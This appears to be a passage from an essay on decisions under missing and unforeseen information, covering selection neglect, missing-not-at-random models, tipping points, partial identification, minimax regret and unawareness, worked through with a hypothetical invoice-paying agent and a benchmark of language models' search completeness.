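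The people with half the arguments rated their information just as adequate as the control group did, and felt just as competent to decide. They were also more confident in their advice, rating their confidence 71 out of 100, compared with 65. Their advice depended heavily on which half they had read. About 88% of those who saw only the arguments for merging recommended it, compared with 55% of the control group and about 23% of those who saw only the arguments against.

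Some of these participants then read the missing arguments. Their confidence fell slightly. Most kept their original view, but enough switched that the group recommended merging about as often as the control group. So the missing information mattered to the decision, although people hadn't noticed it was missing.

Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge the objection that participants couldn't have known about the arguments they hadn't seen. The objection is fair, but an article with three arguments for one side and none for the other suggests that something is missing. The school was also fictional, and people with firm opinions might be harder to persuade.

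The objection doesn't apply to the experiment in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), because participants knew exactly how the computer hid information from them. The computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the other numbers on the side they had guessed, plus enough others to make at least three, and hid the rest. Everyone had to pass a test on these rules before starting.

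In one round, most participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. They had guessed "above 100", so they could infer that the two hidden numbers were below 100 and would be 70 each on average. The best estimate is therefore (520 + 140)/6 = 110, while the average of the visible numbers is 130. The median answer was 120. In a control group of 38 people, the computer also displayed a 70 for each hidden number, and the median answer was 110.

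The 74 people in the main group scored an average of 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group on a scale from 0 for the correct inference to 1 for ignoring the hidden numbers completely. But individuals differed widely, and in the main group and two similar ones, 60% of people typically either made the correct inference or ignored the hidden numbers completely.

Enke then tested whether people found the correction too hard or never thought of the hidden numbers. Several results support the second explanation:

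- Nearly 80% of participants gave the right answer when asked directly for the average of numbers above or below 100.
- People made much the same mistake when the computer hid numbers at random, so that there was no bias to correct.
- They neglected the hidden numbers more when the visible ones were harder to add up, even though the hidden ones were no harder to work out.
- A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut the median neglect from 0.5 to 0.1, and the average from 0.5 to 0.3.

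Feedback on earlier rounds made no difference. People learned that their estimates were wrong, but not that the hidden numbers were the reason.

A reminder may not be enough when people don't know how the information was selected. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, gave each participant an urn in which 10%, 40% or 60% of the balls were red, with equal probability. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, showed every red one, and showed each blue one with a probability of only 10%. Participants then guessed the share of red balls. There were three groups of 62 people, and a group that corrected for the hidden balls should have guessed 60% about a third of the time:

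| What participants knew | How often they guessed 60% red |
|---|---|
| The exact rule for hiding balls | 31.3% |
| That some balls were hidden, but not the rule | 53.1% |
| Nothing about hidden balls | 56.6% |

The warning made little difference to people who didn't know the rule, and all three groups were about equally confident. People who knew the rule did well, unlike many of Enke's participants, who also knew the rule for their task. López-Pérez and colleagues suspect that the task's simplicity matters too, which fits Enke's finding that people neglect hidden numbers less when the sums are easier.

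If language models make the same mistake, a general reminder that something may be missing would do little to help a billing agent. A list of the documents that should come with an invoice, showing how often each is missing from valid and invalid invoices, would probably help more. The agent could then check for missing documents and compare the ratio of the two rates for each one with 1.9.

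## Bounding the effect when the reason is unknown

An agent can learn how often a document is missing from invalid invoices only if someone has identified the invalid ones. Suppose a firm asked its clerks to check 100 past invoices. They checked 80 and found 4 (5%) invalid. They left the other 20 unread, and nobody knows why.

The billing agent needs the rate for all 100 invoices, because a new invoice could be like either the checked or the unread ones. If the unread invoices are like the checked ones, the rate is 5% and paying is worth 4.5 on average. If they are much worse, the overall rate could exceed the 9.1% decision threshold, and the agent should hold.

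### Why the records can't settle the question

Compare two explanations of the firm's records. In the first, the clerks skipped invoices at random. In the second, they mostly skipped bad ones.

| | Skipped at random | Skipped mostly bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid among the 80 checked | 4 | 4 |
| Invalid among the 20 unread | 1 | 8 |
| Overall rate | 5% | 12% |
| Share of invalid invoices left unread | 20% | 67% |
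| Share of valid invoices left unread | 20% | 14% |
| Value of paying | 4.5 | −3.2 |

Both explanations fit the records exactly, but the agent should pay under the first and hold under the second. Checking more invoices in the same way wouldn't help, because it would only give more precise figures for the rate among checked invoices and the share left unread, which are the same under both explanations.

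Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, show that the problem is general. Any model of incomplete data, with M recording which values are missing, splits into three factors:

$$P(x_{obs},x_{mis},M)=P(M)\,P(x_{obs}\mid M)\,P(x_{mis}\mid x_{obs},M)$$

The records provide information about the first two factors. The third is the distribution of the values in cases where they are missing, so it comes entirely from the analyst's assumptions. Replacing it with another distribution leaves the fit to the observed data unchanged, so a good fit is no evidence about whether values are missing at random.

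The 2008 recipe for building the at-random version needs a correction. It fills each gap using the original model's overall distribution. Under the second explanation, that would make 12% of the unread invoices invalid, compared with 5% of the checked ones, so they still wouldn't be missing at random. Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa explain in *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) that the recipe works only if it leaves the overall distribution unchanged. Here it would lower the overall rate from 12% to 6.4%. An at-random explanation still exists, as other statisticians proved in 1997 for data with finitely many possible values, but its overall distribution may be different, and in this case its rate is 5%. Explanations that fit equally well can therefore give different values for the one number the agent needs.

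A survey in Slovenia shows how far apart such explanations can be. A month before the country voted on independence from Yugoslavia, its government asked people whether they favoured independence and whether they would vote. Many answered "don't know" to one or both questions. The government would count anyone who stayed at home as a no, so analysts wanted the share who would both attend and vote yes. Molenberghs and colleagues report these estimates:

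| Treatment of the missing answers | Share voting yes |
|---|---|
| Count them all as no, or all as yes | 69.4% to 90.4% |
| Nine models with different reasons for the gaps | 74.1% to 89.2% |
| An earlier not-at-random model | 78.2% |
| Two earlier at-random models | 88.3% and 89.2% |
| Actual vote | 88.5% |

Some of the nine models matched the observed answers perfectly but disagreed widely about the missing ones, so nobody could have picked the right model before the vote. Molenberghs and colleagues take the result as support for using an at-random model as the main analysis. But this is one survey, and a supplier with a false invoice has more to hide than someone who tells a pollster "don't know."

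Records can sometimes contradict a particular model. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) counts the free parameters in three classes of model for two yes-or-no facts. Each class has 7, while an unrestricted description of the observed data has 8, so the data can conflict with the model. But even when a model passes such a test, other models fit the data equally well. The invoice records provide only two free numbers, the share unread and the rate among checked invoices. The at-random explanation also has two free parameters, so the records cannot test it.

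### Modelling how the gaps arose

The analyst can't get the missing factor from the records, so they have to assume something about it. *Selection models* make the strongest assumptions. They combine a distribution for the complete data with a rule for how the chance that a value is missing depends on the values, including the missing one. If the agent assumes that clerks skip invalid invoices three times as often as valid ones, the overall rate is about 8.2%. The agent should then pay, though paying is worth only about 0.9.

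That answer depends on the figure of three. Analysts often estimate that figure from the data, but only by assuming a mathematical form for the model, such as a bell-shaped distribution. If the assumed form is wrong, the estimate can be wrong too, and the observed data may not show the error.

A selection model is more believable if something affects the chance that a value is missing but is unrelated to the value itself. In HIV surveys, for example, people who know or suspect that they are infected may refuse a blood test. In a 2009 survey in rural South Africa, only 35% of women and 27% of men gave blood. *Adjusting HIV prevalence estimates for non-participation* describes how researchers used the identity of the interviewer to correct for refusals. Some interviewers are more persuasive than others, and which interviewer visits is unlikely to depend on whether the resident is infected.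 The extra people who agree to a test when the interviewer is persuasive therefore give some idea of what refusers are like.

The method still has to extrapolate to people who would refuse any interviewer. *Validation, Replication, and Sensitivity Testing of Heckman-Type Selection Models* notes that economists use such models widely, but they have rarely been applied in epidemiology, where they are controversial. The usual alternative fills in missing results from people's other characteristics, assuming the results are missing at random. According to *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates*, this has given figures very similar to those from tested people alone. The agreement isn't very reassuring, since both methods would miss people who refuse because they know they are infected.

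A firm could use its clerks in the same way. Suppose it had divided the 100 invoices at random between two clerks. One read 48 of 50 and found 2 invalid, while the other read 32 of 50 and also found 2. Even if both invoices that the first clerk skipped were invalid, the rate in that pile would be 8%, which is below the threshold. Because the split was random, the other pile should have about the same rate, so the agent should pay. With only 50 invoices in each pile, the rates could differ a lot by chance, and a firm would want many more invoices before relying on this.

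### Shifting the unseen cases

*Pattern-mixture models* make a weaker and more open assumption. The analyst describes the seen and unseen cases separately, and states how far apart they are. That distance is the *sensitivity parameter*, a number the data can't supply. For the invoices, let k be the rate among unread invoices divided by the rate among checked ones. The overall rate is then:

$$0.8\times5\%+0.2\times5\%\times k=(4+k)\%$$

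The value of paying is 5.6 − 1.1k, so the agent can see the effect of each assumption at once:

| k | Rate among unread | Overall rate | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4% | 5.6 |
| 1 (missing at random) | 5% | 5% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 15% | 7% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 25% | 9% | 0.1 |
| 8 | 40% | 12% | −3.2 |
| 20 | 100% | 24% | −16.4 |

With more complicated data, analysts do this by simulation. *Sensitivity analysis method in the presence of a missing not at random ordinal independent variable* (2025) describes a method in which the analyst fills in the gaps several times as if values were missing at random, shifts the filled-in values by a chosen amount, then analyses each completed copy and combines the results.

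The analyst also has to judge how wide a range to try. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) uses the method to allow for missing readings in an evaluation of medical AI. It shifts the log odds for the missing readings by up to 2 in either direction. The estimated difference moves by less than 0.4 percentage points in each of two models, but in one of them it changes sign. A small movement can matter if the estimate was already close to a threshold. With the same shifts, anywhere from 0.7% to 28% of the unread invoices could be invalid, and the agent's choice would change near the upper end of that range.

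### The tipping point

An agent that can't defend any single value of k can calculate the *tipping point*, which is how large k would have to be to change its choice. Paying is worth zero when 5.6 = 1.1k, so the tipping point is about k = 5.1. At that value, about 25.5% of the unread invoices would be invalid. If five of the 20 unread invoices were invalid, the overall rate would be 9%, just under the threshold, and a sixth would change the choice.

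A different rate matters if the agent can tell which sort of invoice it has. If the clerks left handwritten invoices unread and the new invoice is handwritten, the agent should use the rate among unread invoices, which passes 9.1% when k is only 1.8.

Drug trials use tipping points to deal with patients who leave early. Oodally, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain the main method in *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints*. The analyst estimates how often patients in each group relapse or die, then assumes a higher rate for patients in the treatment group after they leave. The analyst raises that rate step by step, simulating the missing outcomes each time, until the drug's benefit disappears. A cruder version picks some of the departed patients at random, treats them as having relapsed or died on the day they left, and then increases their number. Regulators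 often see such versions because they are easy to compute, although they have less theoretical justification.

In a trial of the breast cancer drug neratinib that Oodally and colleagues discuss, 5.6% of patients on the drug left early, compared with 1.8% on placebo. They stress that such an imbalance doesn't show bias by itself, but would bias the result if the patients who left had a different prognosis from those who stayed. They also warn that a distant tipping point measures how robust a conclusion is but doesn't show that the original assumption was right.

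### Is 5.1 plausible?

The tipping point is useful only if somebody can judge whether the true value might lie beyond it, which is easier when the figure is restated as a claim about behaviour. For k to reach 5.1, the clerks must have left unread about 56% of invalid invoices but only 16% of valid ones. A broken scanner is unlikely to produce that difference, but clerks who put difficult invoices aside might, as might suppliers who send illegible copies on purpose. In the earlier example of delivery confirmations, invoices without one were 5.3 times as likely to be invalid as those with one, so a ratio of 5.1 requires no more selection than in that example.

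The agent can also compare what it knows about the two groups. Suppose 10 of the checked invoices came from new suppliers and 2 of those were invalid, while only 2 of the other 70 were invalid. If 12 of the 20 unread invoices came from new suppliers, the agent should expect about 2.6 of the 20 to be invalid, which makes k about 2.6. Unrecorded differences would have to nearly double that rate to change the choice. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, but it is a better starting point than k = 1.

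The most direct evidence comes from reading some of the unread invoices. To be certain that paying is right, the agent would have to read 15 and find them all valid, because the remaining five couldn't take the rate past the threshold even if all were invalid. If it can accept a small chance of error, it can read far fewer. If six of the 20 were invalid, a random sample of eight would include none of them only 2.4% of the time. The sample must be random because the invoices that are easiest to find may also be the most likely to be valid.

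If the firm has previously gone back and read a batch it had skipped, the ratio it found then is a reasonable guide to k now, as long as the clerks' reasons for skipping invoices haven't changed.

### Bounds without assumptions

An agent with no idea of k can still put limits on the overall rate. The economist Charles Manski derived them in 1989 from a basic rule of probability:

$$P(\text{invalid})=P(\text{invalid}\mid\text{checked})\,P(\text{checked})+P(\text{invalid}\mid\text{unread})\,P(\text{unread})$$

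The records supply every term on the right except the rate among unread invoices, which must lie between 0 and 1. The overall rate of invalid invoices is therefore between 4% and 24%. When the data fix a range but not a single value, this is called *partial identification*. The range is always as wide as the share of cases that are missing, here 20 percentage points.

If the whole range had been on one side of the threshold, the agent could have decided without asking why the invoices were unread. With the same 4 invalid invoices but only 5 of the 100 unread, at most 9% could be invalid, and paying would be right whatever the unread invoices contained.

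More data of the same kind can't narrow the range. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, combine both sources of error in one figure. If a share c of cases is seen, N is the number seen and nothing is known about the others, their total margin of error is:

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{c^2/N+(1-c)^2}$$

For the 80 checked invoices this is 11.0 percentage points. If the clerks had checked 8,000 out of 10,000, it would still be 10.0.

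Election polls are an extreme case. In the summer of 2024, a New York Times/Siena College poll got responses from 1,532 of the more than 113,000 voters it tried to reach, a response rate of about 1.4%. Of those who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump. The pollsters reported a margin of error of 2.8 points, which covers only random sampling error. With no assumptions about the people who didn't respond, Trump's true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Dominitz and Manski don't claim that pollsters know this little, and they also calculate narrower ranges for those who can put a limit on how much nonrespondents differ from respondents. The example shows how much of a poll's apparent precision comes from assumptions about nonrespondents.

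### Choosing within a range

The agent still has to pay or hold. *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions* (Manski, 2019) compares the main rules for choosing when the true state could be anything in a set. These rules differ in how they treat bad outcomes.

*Maximin* picks the option with the best worst case, like the gamma-maximin rule described earlier. Paying could be worth as little as −16.4, and holding is always worth 0, so the agent should hold. Under maximin, it should hold even if the rate could be no higher than 10%, giving up a possible gain of 5.6 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic", and Manski adds that when it is used to choose treatments, the choice commonly doesn't depend on a trial's results.

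*Minimax regret* looks at how far each action could fall short of the best one. This shortfall, called regret, is zero when the agent happens to choose correctly. For a fixed action, the largest regret is at one end of the range:

| | Regret if the rate is 4% | Regret if the rate is 24% | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Hold | 5.6 | 0 | 5.6 |
| Pay 25.5% of invoices at random | 4.17 | 4.17 | 4.17 |

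If the agent must treat all such invoices alike, it should hold. It can do better by paying some and holding others, because the two possible mistakes then partly offset each other. Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, gives the formula for the best share. If the value of paying lies between L, which is negative, and U, which is positive, the agent should pay a share:

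$$\frac{U}{U-L}=\frac{5.6}{5.6+16.4}\approx25.5\%$$

This figure equals the tipping point for the unread invoices because the value of paying falls in a straight line as the rate among those invoices rises from 0 to 100%, and is positive for the first 25.5% of that range. Under the rule, the agent therefore pays in proportion to the share of the range where paying has positive value.

Minimax regret responds to the range more sensibly than maximin does. If the overall rate is at most 10%, the agent should pay 85% of invoices, or all of them if it can't randomise. Manski also argues that regret is the right measure because it shows how much a missing fact could worsen the agent's decision.

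### Objections to minimax regret

The share of 25.5% depends on the rate among checked invoices being exactly 5%, but 80 invoices give only an estimate of that rate. With noisy data, there may be no single best rule. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study a large class of such problems with normally distributed errors. They prove that when the data leave a wide enough range of possibilities open, infinitely many rules achieve the same minimax regret, and these can recommend different actions for the same data. The agent also can't reduce the options by discarding rules that do worse than another in some states and never better, because no rule in these problems fits that description.

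Montiel Olea and colleagues' main example is a government considering a policy already tried in a similar country. The effect at home may differ from the effect abroad by up to a known amount. If that amount is less than about 1.25 times the standard error of the foreign estimate, there is one best rule, and it never randomises. If the amount is larger, many rules tie for best. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest choosing the one that randomises least often. It adopts the policy if the estimate is well above zero, rejects it if the estimate is well below, and randomises only in between. This is a reasonable way to choose, but minimax regret doesn't itself require a preference for less randomising.

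In *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, Yata (2023) found an exact rule for these problems and applied it to a programme that built schools in 132 villages in Burkina Faso. The government chose villages by a score, so there was no evidence of what a school would do in a village that scored too low. Assuming that outcomes change only gradually with the score, the best choice under the rule is not to build schools in the highest-scoring fifth of the villages left out, because the gain in enrolment wouldn't justify the cost. This result holds for a plausible range of assumptions about how gradual the change is, which makes it more persuasive than a result for one assumed value.

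Randomising may also be unacceptable to the firm. If the agent pays a quarter of identical invoices by lot, some suppliers are paid while others wait, and the firm would struggle to explain this to an auditor. If the firm forbids randomising, the agent should hold the invoices, and its worst regret rises from 4.17 to 5.6.

A deeper objection is that the answer depends on which rule is chosen. For the invoices, maximin leads to holding, minimax regret to holding or randomising, and an optimistic rule that looks only at the best case to paying. Cui concludes that under partial identification a decision can be best only by a chosen criterion, and suggests asking the people affected how they feel about risk.

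Cui also describes a paradox in which dividing cases into groups makes a decision worse, although finer detail usually helps. In an invented example, a treatment helps two groups equally, but the analyst uses only bounds on its effect because treated and untreated people may differ in hidden ways. With bounds for everyone together, minimax regret correctly recommends the treatment. With separate bounds for each group, it recommends the treatment for one group but wrongly rejects it for the other, whose bounds extend further toward harm than benefit.

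Cui's practical advice is to start with an ordinary analysis and depart from it only where the bounds rule out its answer. In data on whether further education raised the earnings of 3,010 young men, this approach changed the recommendation for 53 of them. For the invoices, the ordinary analysis favours paying and the bounds don't rule that out, so the agent would pay. The minimax-regret choice without randomising is the opposite. Following Cui's advice is wise only if the at-random assumption is at least somewhat credible.

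### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian would object that the agent surely has some idea of k and can express it as a probability distribution. For example, it might give a 70% chance that k is 1, a 20% chance that it is 3 and a 10% chance that it is 8. The average is 2.1, so paying is worth 5.6 − 1.1 × 2.1 = 3.29, and the agent should pay.

The distribution also gives a single value of information. If the agent learned k, it would hold in the one case in ten where k is 8 and avoid an average loss of 3.2, so learning k is worth 0.32 per invoice. The agent can reuse the answer, so if it expects a thousand more invoices of this kind, reading the 20 old ones is worth up to 320. Without a distribution, the agent knows only that learning k would gain between 0 and 16.4 per invoice if it would otherwise pay, and between 0 and 5.6 if it would otherwise hold.

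The choice depends only on the average of k, which makes this reply stronger. The agent has to say whether that average is above or below 5.1, not defend a whole distribution, and the evidence from suppliers, past batches and samples may be enough for that.

Manski doesn't object to averaging when the agent has a credible distribution, but people often don't have one, and Bayesians have never agreed on a default to use instead. In the invoice example, the choice of distribution changes both the decision and the value of learning the rate. If the agent treats every rate among the unread invoices from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the average is 50%, so it should hold, and learning the rate is worth 0.71 per invoice. Another standard default, named after Harold Jeffreys, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%. The agent should still hold, but learning the rate is now worth 1.23. With the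 distribution in the first example, the agent should pay, and learning the rate is worth 0.32.

More data won't settle such disagreements as it normally would, because checked invoices carry no information about k unless the agent already assumes some link between the two groups. Without that assumption, an agent that starts with a bad guess will still have it after 10,000 more checks. The value of information is even more sensitive to the starting guess than the choice is. If the chance that k is 8 rises from 10% to 20%, and the chance that k is 1 falls by the same amount, the agent still pays, but the value of learning k doubles to 0.64.

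As a compromise, the agent can use as much of a distribution as it can support. If it is confident only that its average for k should be between 1 and 4, it should pay, because every average in that range is below 5.1. If the range were 3 to 8, it could apply minimax regret to that range alone. The value of paying would then be between −3.2 and 2.3. If the agent can't randomise, it should hold, and its worst regret would be 2.3 instead of 5.6.

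The firm may be able to avoid the dispute, because the reversible payment described earlier is the best action anywhere from 4% to 24%. An agent that can make such a payment should do so whatever the 20 unread invoices contain.

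## Allowing for facts that nobody has thought of

All the methods so far need a list of possibilities. An agent may not know how common forged invoices are, but it has to know that forgery exists before it can put a range on its probability or ask what a missing document suggests about it. Being unaware of forgery is different from thinking it unlikely.

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, a book on the philosophy of decision-making, Steele and Stefánsson define an agent as aware of a possibility if the agent could take it into account in a decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this definition, early industrialists were unaware of the greenhouse effect, and someone choosing a career is unaware of their health if they forget to consider it. This broad definition suits language models because a model might explain invoice fraud well when asked but not take it into account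 when paying a bill.

### Why the usual calculation misses them

The value-of-information formula gives no weight to anything outside the agent's list of states, which can be incomplete in two ways. Steele and Stefánsson describe a tenant deciding whether to buy a flat who has considered only whether the rent will go up. If the tenant realises that the landlord might sell, the list gains a possibility that is inconsistent with the others. They call this change *expansion*. If the tenant realises that interest rates might rise, each possibility that involves buying splits in two. They call this *refinement*.

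For the billing agent, a genuine invoice with altered bank details would be an expansion. A refinement can matter just as much, even if the agent's averages are right. Suppose the agent correctly believes that paying a valid invoice gains 10 on average. It doesn't know that nine in ten of these payments gain 20, while the tenth loses 80 because the supplier is under sanctions and the firm has to pay a fine. The agent is still right that paying is worth 4.5. But it believes that perfect information is worth 5 instead of 12.6, because it doesn't know that the information would let it avoid the fines.

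### Adding a catch-all state

The simplest remedy is to add a state called "something else" and guess its probability and payoffs. Let c be the chance of something else, and let X be the average extra loss it would bring if the agent pays instead of holding, beyond the losses already counted. Paying is then worth 4.5 − cX, so the agent should hold if X is above 4.5/c:

| Chance of something else | Extra loss above which the agent should hold |
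|---|---|
| 1% | 450 |
| 2% | 225 |
| 5% | 90 |

An unforeseen event that would hurt the firm equally whether the agent paid or held has no effect on the choice.

Steele and Stefánsson use a catch-all to explain caution about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. A policymaker who maximises expected utility could prefer to go ahead under every outcome they can describe, but still decide against it because they expect the outcomes they can't describe to be bad enough.

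In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014), the economists Karni and Vierø give a formal version in which every action can lead to a consequence called "none of the above". For a patient with two possible medicines, each of which can succeed, fail or do something unknown, there are nine states, and the patient can fully describe only four of them. The utility of the unknown consequence reflects whether the patient fears or welcomes surprises. Karni and Vierø also note that a discovery can make people think there is more left to discover. Explorers who mapped a new region left fewer regions to explore, but the discovery of DNA's structure opened up new questions. An agent that finds a gap in its list therefore shouldn't automatically assume that the list is now closer to complete.

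With a catch-all, the agent's choice may depend entirely on its guesses about how likely "something else" is and how much extra loss it would cause. If the chance is 2%, the agent should pay if the extra loss is 200 but hold if it is 250, and it may have no grounds for preferring either figure. The agent also can't tell from a catch-all what to look up.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that an agent can't grasp a catch-all meant to cover every other way the world might be, because it would need some idea of the full set of possibilities. They accept only a more modest catch-all, covering what the agent suspects it has left out. They also argue that its payoff needn't just measure how much the agent likes surprises. A policymaker can consider how the unforeseen effects of earlier technologies turned out, and a firm can look at past losses that nobody had foreseen.

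### Revising beliefs after a discovery

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) propose a rule for how an agent should revise its probabilities when it learns of a new possibility. In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules out some states, and the agent redistributes their probability among the remaining states in proportion to what each already had. Under reverse Bayesianism, the agent shifts probability to the new state from the old ones in proportion to what each had, so the ratios between the old states stay the same.

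Suppose the agent learns that intruders sometimes alter the bank details on genuine invoices, and decides that this has happened to 4% of them. It multiplies each old probability by 0.96:

| State | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 95% | 91.2% |
| Forged | 3% | 2.88% |
| Duplicate | 2% | 1.92% |
| Genuine, with altered bank details | not on the list | 4% |

If paying an altered invoice also loses 100, the value of paying falls from 4.5 to 0.32, and the value of perfect information rises from 5 to 8.8. The discovery also changes what the agent should look up. Phoning the supplier to confirm the bank details, which was worth nothing in the old calculation, is now worth 4 if the call always reveals an alteration.

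The rule doesn't specify how much probability the agent should give the new state, although the decision may depend on it. Here, holding would be the better choice if that probability were above about 4.3%.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that even the constant ratios are sometimes wrong. In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after saying they had to work late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you, which you hadn't thought of. This should make an affair less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, but reverse Bayesianism would keep that ratio fixed. The rule is reasonable when the new possibility doesn't affect how the old ones compare, but an agent has to check this each time. The original rule also assumes that a discovery never rules out an old state. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey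 and Vierø (2020) later removed that restriction.

### Expecting to become more aware

An agent can expect to discover something it hasn't thought of, especially in a new or complicated situation like those where it has overlooked things before. It can't plan for a particular discovery, because it would need to have thought of it already.

Steele and Stefánsson propose a rule for this case, *Awareness Reflection*. An agent's current belief in a proposition should equal the average of the beliefs it expects to have once it is more aware, as long as nothing else will distort its judgment. If an agent breaks this rule, a bookmaker could offer it a series of bets that each seem fair to it but together guarantee it a loss.

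They illustrate the rule with a person deciding whether to go to the beach, who gives sunshine a 40% chance, cloud 40% and some other weather 20%. The person expects that, once they work out what the other weather might be, they will give either sunshine 60% and cloud 20%, or sunshine 20% and cloud 60%, with equal probability. Sunshine and cloud each average 40% across the two cases, which matches their current probabilities, so the person obeys Awareness Reflection. The person also knows they will break reverse Bayesianism, because sunshine and cloud are equally likely now but one will later seem three times as likely as the other.

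The rule only requires consistency, so the agent can't derive the 20% from it. But the rule is useful to an agent with a record of problems it has missed. Suppose a colleague has often reviewed the agent's decisions for such problems, and these reviews raised the agent's estimate of invalidity by two percentage points on average. The agent should then start from 7% instead of 5%.

The agent can also use such a record to estimate what a review is worth before anyone knows what it will find. Suppose a review leaves the estimate unchanged on average, but lowers it from 5% to 2% three-quarters of the time and raises it to 14% otherwise. At 14%, paying loses 5.4 on average, so the agent would hold. The review avoids that loss a quarter of the time, so it is worth a quarter of 5.4, or 1.35. This assumes that the review doesn't uncover a new kind of loss, which would make the review worth more.

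### Counting the faults seen only once

Records can also show how likely the agent is to meet something new. The usual estimate is the *Good–Turing rule*, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Under this rule, the chance that the next case is of a new kind is roughly the share of past cases whose kind has appeared only once.

Suppose the firm's clerks noted every fault, serious or trivial, on the 80 invoices they checked. They found nothing wrong with 65, a wrong date on eight, a missing order number on four, and three other faults on one invoice each. If one of the 80, picked at random, had arrived last, it would have shown a new fault only if it was one of the three whose fault appeared on no other invoice. The chance of that is 3/80, or 3.75%. If the next invoice comes from the same source as the others, its chance of showing a new fault should be about the same.

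The agent can use this figure for the catch-all. Since 4.5/0.0375 = 120, paying stops being the best choice if new faults cost on average more than 120 beyond the losses already counted. Paying an ordinary invalid invoice instead of a valid one leaves the firm 110 worse off, because it loses 100 and misses a gain of 10. New faults would therefore have to be worse on average than ordinary invalid invoices to change the decision. Since many faults are harmless, the agent can reasonably pay.

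That conclusion is fragile because it depends on so few invoices. If just one fault had appeared exactly once, the estimate would be 1.25% and the break-even cost would be 360. If six had, the figures would be 7.5% and 60. The estimate also depends on how finely the clerks sort the faults. If they had put the three rare ones under a single heading, no fault would have appeared exactly once, and the estimate would be zero.

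The rule mainly assumes that future cases resemble past ones. It fails if fraudsters keep inventing new tricks, or if the clerks didn't skip invoices at random, for example because they left the strange-looking ones unread. The rule also counts only faults that somebody can recognise, and an invoice with altered bank details may look normal until the real supplier complains.

The rule also leaves out the stakes. If a new kind of fraud could cost the firm 10,000, the risk would outweigh the gain from paying even if the fraud affected only one invoice in 2,000, and a sample of 80 would probably include no examples of it. The firm can limit the stakes, for example by capping what the agent may pay without approval.

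### Whether a model knows how much it has not found

An agent searching for information faces a similar problem, because it has to judge how much is left to find. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on this, using 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 surveys of machine-learning research. A model saw only the summary of an article and wrote queries to find the rest. Each query returned the passages similar enough to it in meaning. The researchers knew every passage in the article, so they could measure exactly what share the model had found.

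At best, the models found 42.5% of the passages for Wikipedia and 29.2% for the surveys. Some of the shortfall may be due to the search tool, which sometimes returns nothing for a sensible query. But the models also did better when they were shown where the gaps were. Qwen3-235B found 57.6% of the Wikipedia passages when given an outline of the article with the missing passages marked, compared with 41.0% when shown only what it had already found.

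In a separate test, Kim and colleagues gave each model part of an article and asked what share of the whole it had. Four of the six models did worse than if they had guessed the average share every time. All of them guessed too high when they had almost none of the article, and Gemini 2.0 Flash often guessed that it had almost all of it. GPT-oss-120b was the most accurate.

The researchers then measured each model's typical error on articles with known answers, and used it to turn the model's estimates into ranges that contain the true share 90% of the time. The ranges extend 37 to 74 percentage points on either side of the estimate. Even if the best model estimated that it had found half of a Wikipedia article, the range would be about 12% to 88%, which is too wide for an agent to use in deciding when to stop searching.

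All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. The task was also harder than necessary, because the models saw each passage only once and weren't told how many queries had returned it. An agent that kept count could apply the Good–Turing idea that if most passages have come up only once, there are probably many more to find. The estimate would be rough, since an agent's queries aren't random draws and may all miss the same part of the subject.

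### Errors inside the agent's own model

An agent may suspect that its calculation leaves something out, and know which part is doubtful but not what is missing. *When is a model good enough?* (Strong and Oakley, 2014) presents a method for this situation and applies it to a health economics model. Such a model consists of smaller functions that each calculate an intermediate quantity. The analyst adds a *discrepancy term* to each function to represent the difference between its output and the true value, and gives that term a probability distribution. The analyst then calculates the value of learning each term, as for any other unknown.

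Analysts who doubt a model often average several models, weighting each by how well it fits the data. Strong (2012), in *Managing Structural Uncertainty in Health Economic Decision Models*, explains that this is difficult in health economics because nobody has observed the total costs and health effects of every option. Analysts can instead use judgment to choose distributions for discrepancy terms. These distributions should be wide because such judgments are crude.

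Suppose the billing agent calculates the loss from an invalid invoice as 100, but estimates a 10% chance that the formula leaves out something that would add 200. The average loss is then 120, and paying is worth 9.5 − 6 = 3.5. If the agent learned that the loss was really 300, paying would be worth −5.5, so it would hold the invoice instead. Finding out whether the formula leaves something out is therefore worth 10% of 5.5, or 0.55 per invoice. The agent also estimates that the gain from a valid invoice could be 7 or 13 instead of 10. Finding out the true gain is worth nothing, because paying is still worth 0.65 if the gain is only 7, so the agent would pay in either case. If the firm wants to improve the agent's model, it should therefore start with the losses.

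Strong and Oakley treat the value of learning the terms as a loose upper bound on the value of improving the model, presumably because even a better model would have some errors. For 1,000 invoices, the firm should spend no more than about 550 on improving the formula for losses.

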